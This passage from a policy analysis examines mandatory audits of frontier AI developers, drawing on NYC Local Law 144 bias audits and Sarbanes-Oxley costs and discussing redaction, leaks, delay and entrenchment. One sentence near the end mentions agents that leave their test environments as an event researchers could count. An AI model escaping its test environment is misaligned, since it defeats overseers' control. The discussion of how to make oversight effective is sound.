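Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow a ban on note-taking by auditors. Such a ban provides little protection, because an auditor can still memorize a recipe, and it makes comparing hundreds of test logs much harder. It would be better to let auditors keep notes on a locked computer at the developer's offices and have a security officer check whatever they take out.

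Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. This would protect the original text, but the auditor would need to know that the company had not influenced the summary. Another option is secure hardware, which can encrypt a program's memory while it runs and produce a signed record of which program and model it ran. The auditor could then verify that a test used the released model without holding a copy of it, and the developer could verify that the auditor's program exported only the agreed results. These tools are still hard to use on the largest models.

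### Who decides what the public sees

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full inspection report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. American laws and bills mostly let the developer make the redactions, but they differ on who can check them.

| Law, bill or review | Who redacts | Who can check the redactions |
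|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody routinely, but the developer must keep the original text for five years |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | No official has an explicit right to the full audit report |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | The attorney general, who could request the full report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO reports | The developer | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
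| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | The developer | The independent evaluator, who would comment on them |
| Review of the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | The three researchers, who noted important removals |

The FRONTIER Act has the strongest check because the Under Secretary can rule on disputed passages. But only officials can ask for a ruling, so a journalist or outside researcher who suspected a cover-up would have to persuade an official to request one.

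The permitted reasons for redaction matter as much as who reviews the redactions. The Act lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Read broadly, that phrase could cover the safeguards the public wants to judge. The Act at least requires redactions in IVO reports to be reasonably necessary, but it does not state this limit for compliance audits.

A narrower rule could make an audit's conclusions public and keep the material behind them confidential. In the earlier biological weapons example, the developer could publish the score of 40, the limit of 50 and the auditor's opinion of both without revealing how it trained the model. Publishing the 100 questions would be a mistake because attackers could study them.

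## What mandatory audits have cost and achieved

Illinois's frontier AI audits do not begin until 2028, so arguments about their costs and benefits rest mostly on prediction, but two older American laws offer evidence. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software, but few employers there have published one. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, makes larger public companies hire auditors to check how they keep errors and fraud out of their accounts. The dispute over that law is mainly about its cost to smaller companies.

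### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's formula, in *The Rules of the City of New York*, starts with each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward in the hiring process. The auditor divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. Suppose an employer uses the tool and then interviews 100 of 200 white men and 40 of 100 Hispanic women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, so the impact ratio for Hispanic women is

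0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

If the tool gives applicants a score instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It requires an audit and disclosure of the result, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 would comply by publishing that number. Small samples also make the ratio unreliable. In the example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 1.06, which is too wide to tell a seriously unfair tool from one that slightly favors Hispanic women.

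In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a diligent applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a manager's. Two employers could therefore use the same software but only one need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the city keeps no public register of audits. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell a violation from an exemption,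 which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audit results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. An employer with a bad result might save money by breaking the law, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an unfavorable audit could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

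In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

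The department mostly waited for complaints, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that it received two in two years. Applicants rarely know what software rejected them. Those who phoned to complain might not have got through, because the city's hotline misdirected 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls. The 32 companies reviewed came from lists of employers that had already published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review therefore covered employers that had tried to comply and missed those that had posted nothing.

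*Null Compliance* attributes this to the law, which it says gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but seldom used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part but, as Timko and Schmidt report, declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint or to investigate the 17 potential violations fully.

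Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with new leadership, more money and staff, and a division for data-heavy investigations, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination is still unclear, because researchers do not know which employers use the tools. At least one employer changed its behavior, though perhaps not in the way legislators wanted. It told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs but kept them elsewhere.

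Frontier AI laws avoid several of these problems. Illinois will make large developers register, so officials will know who must get an audit, and a compute threshold leaves less room for interpretation than a test based on how much weight a manager gives a score. The duty also falls on the company that built the model, whereas most New York employers lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data. But AI developers would have at least as strong an incentive as employers to hide a bad result, so a law that relied on developers to post their own audits, without sending the state a copy, could easily repeat New York's experience.

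### What Sarbanes–Oxley cost small companies

Section 404(a) of Sarbanes–Oxley requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion on them.

The law's effects can be estimated because US companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares could delay compliance, while companies just above that line could not. A company with $74 million should otherwise be much like one with $76 million, so if the two groups diverge when the law takes effect, the law is the likely cause. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this comparison and found that compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively, but also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. According to Sequence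 Inc.'s blog post *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley*, a working paper on the same threshold found that audit fees had effectively doubled.

Those were the most expensive years. In 2007 the audit regulator dropped procedures it considered unnecessary, and later increases look smaller. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied 98 companies that lost their exemption from 404(b). GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost the exemption. The fee had risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditors to help them prepare. It rose by $47,000 the year after. GAO cautions that its sample does not represent all public companies.

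The same increase is much harder on a small company. An extra $219,000 is 0.22 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in annual revenue and 0.02 percent for one with $1 billion. One small biotechnology company expected 404(b) to double its $500,000 audit fee and add $400,000 in internal costs.

Evidence that the audits improved financial reporting is mixed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) compared how often different kinds of company issued material restatements, the corrected accounts a company must issue when it discovers a serious error in those it has published.

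| Type of company | Must an auditor check its controls? | Companies with a material restatement, yearly average for 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | No | 2.5% |
| Medium-sized | Yes | 2.7% |
| Largest | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly public ("emerging growth") | No | 4.0% |

Smaller companies without the audit restated their accounts about as often as medium-sized ones with it. Newly public companies restated most often, but they are also younger and have had less time to build good controls. Restatement rates are also hard to interpret, because a good auditor can raise them by finding errors that would otherwise stay hidden.

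Auditors also miss many problems. In a 2023 study that GAO cites, auditors had warned of weak controls at 34 percent of the companies that later had to restate their accounts. The other 66 percent had a favorable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem became public. Financial auditors had detailed standards, a regulator that inspects their work and two decades of practice. Auditors of frontier AI have none of these yet, so they will probably miss more.

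Investors seem to value the checks. GAO cites studies in which newly public companies with lighter disclosure duties sold their first shares at a larger discount than similar companies did before the exemptions. An exemption can therefore save a young company audit fees but make raising money more expensive.

The effect on innovation is more worrying for AI. One study in GAO's review found that companies spent more on research and development after Congress relaxed the rules for newly public firms in 2012. Allen (2025), an accounting professor who testified to a House subcommittee, said that 404(b) may reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young companies of any size. Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* reports that three of the four witnesses mainly criticized the cost of 404(b) and only John Coates of Harvard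 Law School praised the law's benefits. The Republican majority ran the hearing and Democrats had invited Coates, so the three-to-one split is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

The $75 million threshold distorted some companies' decisions. Those with a reason to stay below it invested less than comparable firms, paid out more cash to shareholders and reported lower earnings. Exempting small companies from a rule can therefore discourage them from growing.

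In May 2026 the SEC proposed limiting the 404(b) audit requirement to companies with more than $2 billion in publicly held shares. That would cut the proportion of companies that need the audit from 35 to 19 percent, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. Cooley's *SEC proposes simplified filer status rules and expanded disclosure accommodations* (2026) notes that the companies affected by the wider proposal, which also relaxes other disclosure rules, account for only 6.5 percent of the value of all publicly held shares. The SEC can relieve so many companies at little risk to most investors' money because that money is concentrated in the largest firms. Catastrophic risk from AI need not be concentrated in the companies with the most revenue.

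### How far the comparison goes

Iliev's finding on market value does not show that Sarbanes–Oxley did more harm than good, because a company's market value reflects what its owners gain or lose. A similar finding about frontier AI audits would be even weaker evidence of net harm, since the main beneficiaries would be people who might otherwise die in an attack or an accident, and most of them own no shares in the developer. The audits could be worthwhile for the public even if they slightly reduced every developer's market value.

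Measuring the benefit will also be much harder. Suppose an audit requirement cut the yearly rate of serious failures from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Researchers would need about 1,500 audited companies and 1,500 unaudited ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in one year. There are perhaps ten frontier developers, and catastrophes should be far rarer than restatements. Researchers will have to study more common events instead, such as skipped tests, stolen credentials or agents that leave their test environments.

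Sarbanes–Oxley is a better guide to how audit costs change over time. They jump in the first year and then level off, and they take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. They can also rise later without any change in the law. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing its controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the audit regulator's demands, but the regulator's officials said their standard had not changed since 2007. The first-year cost of an AI audit may therefore be a poor predictor of its cost in the tenth year.

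### Money, delay and leaked know-how

At the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a basic audit costs $600,000, or 0.12 percent of a year's revenue for a company that just reaches the Illinois threshold. Staff time would add to that. In a 2013 survey of Sarbanes–Oxley costs, auditors' fees made up almost half the total, so doubling the fee gives a rough idea of the full cost:

2 × $600,000 = $1.2 million, or 0.24 percent of revenue.

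This cost would be very small for the leading developers. Companies with more than $10 billion in revenue already spend about $1.8 million a year on internal work to comply with Sarbanes–Oxley, according to a survey that GAO cites.

Rules for ordinary AI products can cost developers proportionally more than rules for frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the maker of a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value, many times the share a frontier developer would pay for a basic audit. Complaints about the cost of AI regulation are often more convincing for small firms' hiring tools than for the largest models.

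Delay can cost a frontier developer much more than fees. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. If its release slipped by 12 days, about as long as the government's request held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the developer would forgo

12 × $5 million = $60 million,

which is 100 times the price of a $600,000 audit. Some of that revenue would only arrive later, but a rival might take the rest. The Illinois audit does not cause this kind of delay, because it happens once a year and no release has to wait for it. A law that required an outside assessor's approval before every release would, and its cost would depend mainly on how quickly the assessor worked.

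The cost of leaked know-how depends on how likely a leak is, and nobody can estimate that well. Take a training method that saves a developer $100 million. The expected loss from a leak exceeds a $600,000 audit fee only if the chance of a leak is greater than

$600,000 ÷ $100 million = 0.6 percent,

or about one audit in 170. With the protections that courts and auditors already use for trade secrets, the risk for a yearly compliance audit is plausibly lower than that. It would be higher for evaluators who spend years inside a company and then leave for a competitor. A company worried about leaks could offer an auditor free extra queries in place of some access to the model's internals, the trade-off that Goyal and colleagues measured.

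### Do these rules protect the largest developers?

The entrenchment argument is that rules meant to restrain the leading developers end up protecting them from smaller rivals. Sarbanes–Oxley gives this some support, since its fixed costs fell hardest on small companies. Legislators usually respond with size thresholds, such as SB 53's revenue test or the FRONTIER Act's tiers.

Thresholds work better in frontier AI than they did in accounting because reaching the frontier is already so expensive. A $600,000 audit is 0.6 percent of SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs, so the fee is unlikely to decide whether a company enters the market. Companies should also be less tempted to stay small. For a company with $75 million in publicly held shares, the biotechnology firm's estimate of $900,000 in extra costs would equal 1.2 percent of the value of those shares. A developer that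 crossed the Illinois threshold would pay about 0.24 percent of a year's revenue, so it would have little reason to give up growth to avoid the cost.

Allen's testimony points to a weakness that a revenue threshold doesn't fix. A fast-growing AI start-up might pass $500 million in revenue with a few hundred employees and no compliance department. The SEC's 2026 proposal would give newly registered companies five years before the strictest rules applied, while Illinois allows 90 days to hire an auditor. AI changes much too fast for a five-year delay, but a year of lighter audits might be a reasonable compromise for a company that has just passed the threshold.

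The rules may also affect exempt start-ups indirectly. Once the leading developers all have audits, a hospital or bank might refuse to buy an unaudited model. An audit would cost the start-up money, but it could also win customers who would otherwise trust only famous companies. Outside checks appear to help young firms raise capital in a similar way.

What a rule requires may entrench large companies more than the cost of complying with it. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. The leading developers had written safety frameworks before any state required them, so they had much less to change. A newcomer with a different way of making models safe could have to adopt the incumbents' paperwork on top of its own methods. That risk is a reason for legislators to specify the result they want and let developers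 choose how to achieve it, but only a weak reason to drop audits, since an auditor can check an unusual method as well as a familiar one.

The July 2025 version of SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, included a provision for small but dangerous developers that a threshold leaves out. If the attorney general found that less wealthy developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to propose a way to manage it to the legislature, but he could not have extended the law to them on his own.

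### Measuring SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but its effect is hard to isolate. That year, developers were also preparing for the New York and Illinois laws, European officials began enforcing the AI Act, and the breach at Hugging Face gave every company a reason to review its security. A before-and-after comparison would include changes that had these other causes. Iliev's method would not help either, because too few developers have revenue close to $500 million.

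From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incident reports it receives. If the summary lists very few incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether little went wrong or developers decided that most events fell outside the definition of an incident. Researchers in New York City faced the same problem. California could make the figures much more useful by asking each developer how many possible incidents it reviewed and why it did not report some of them.
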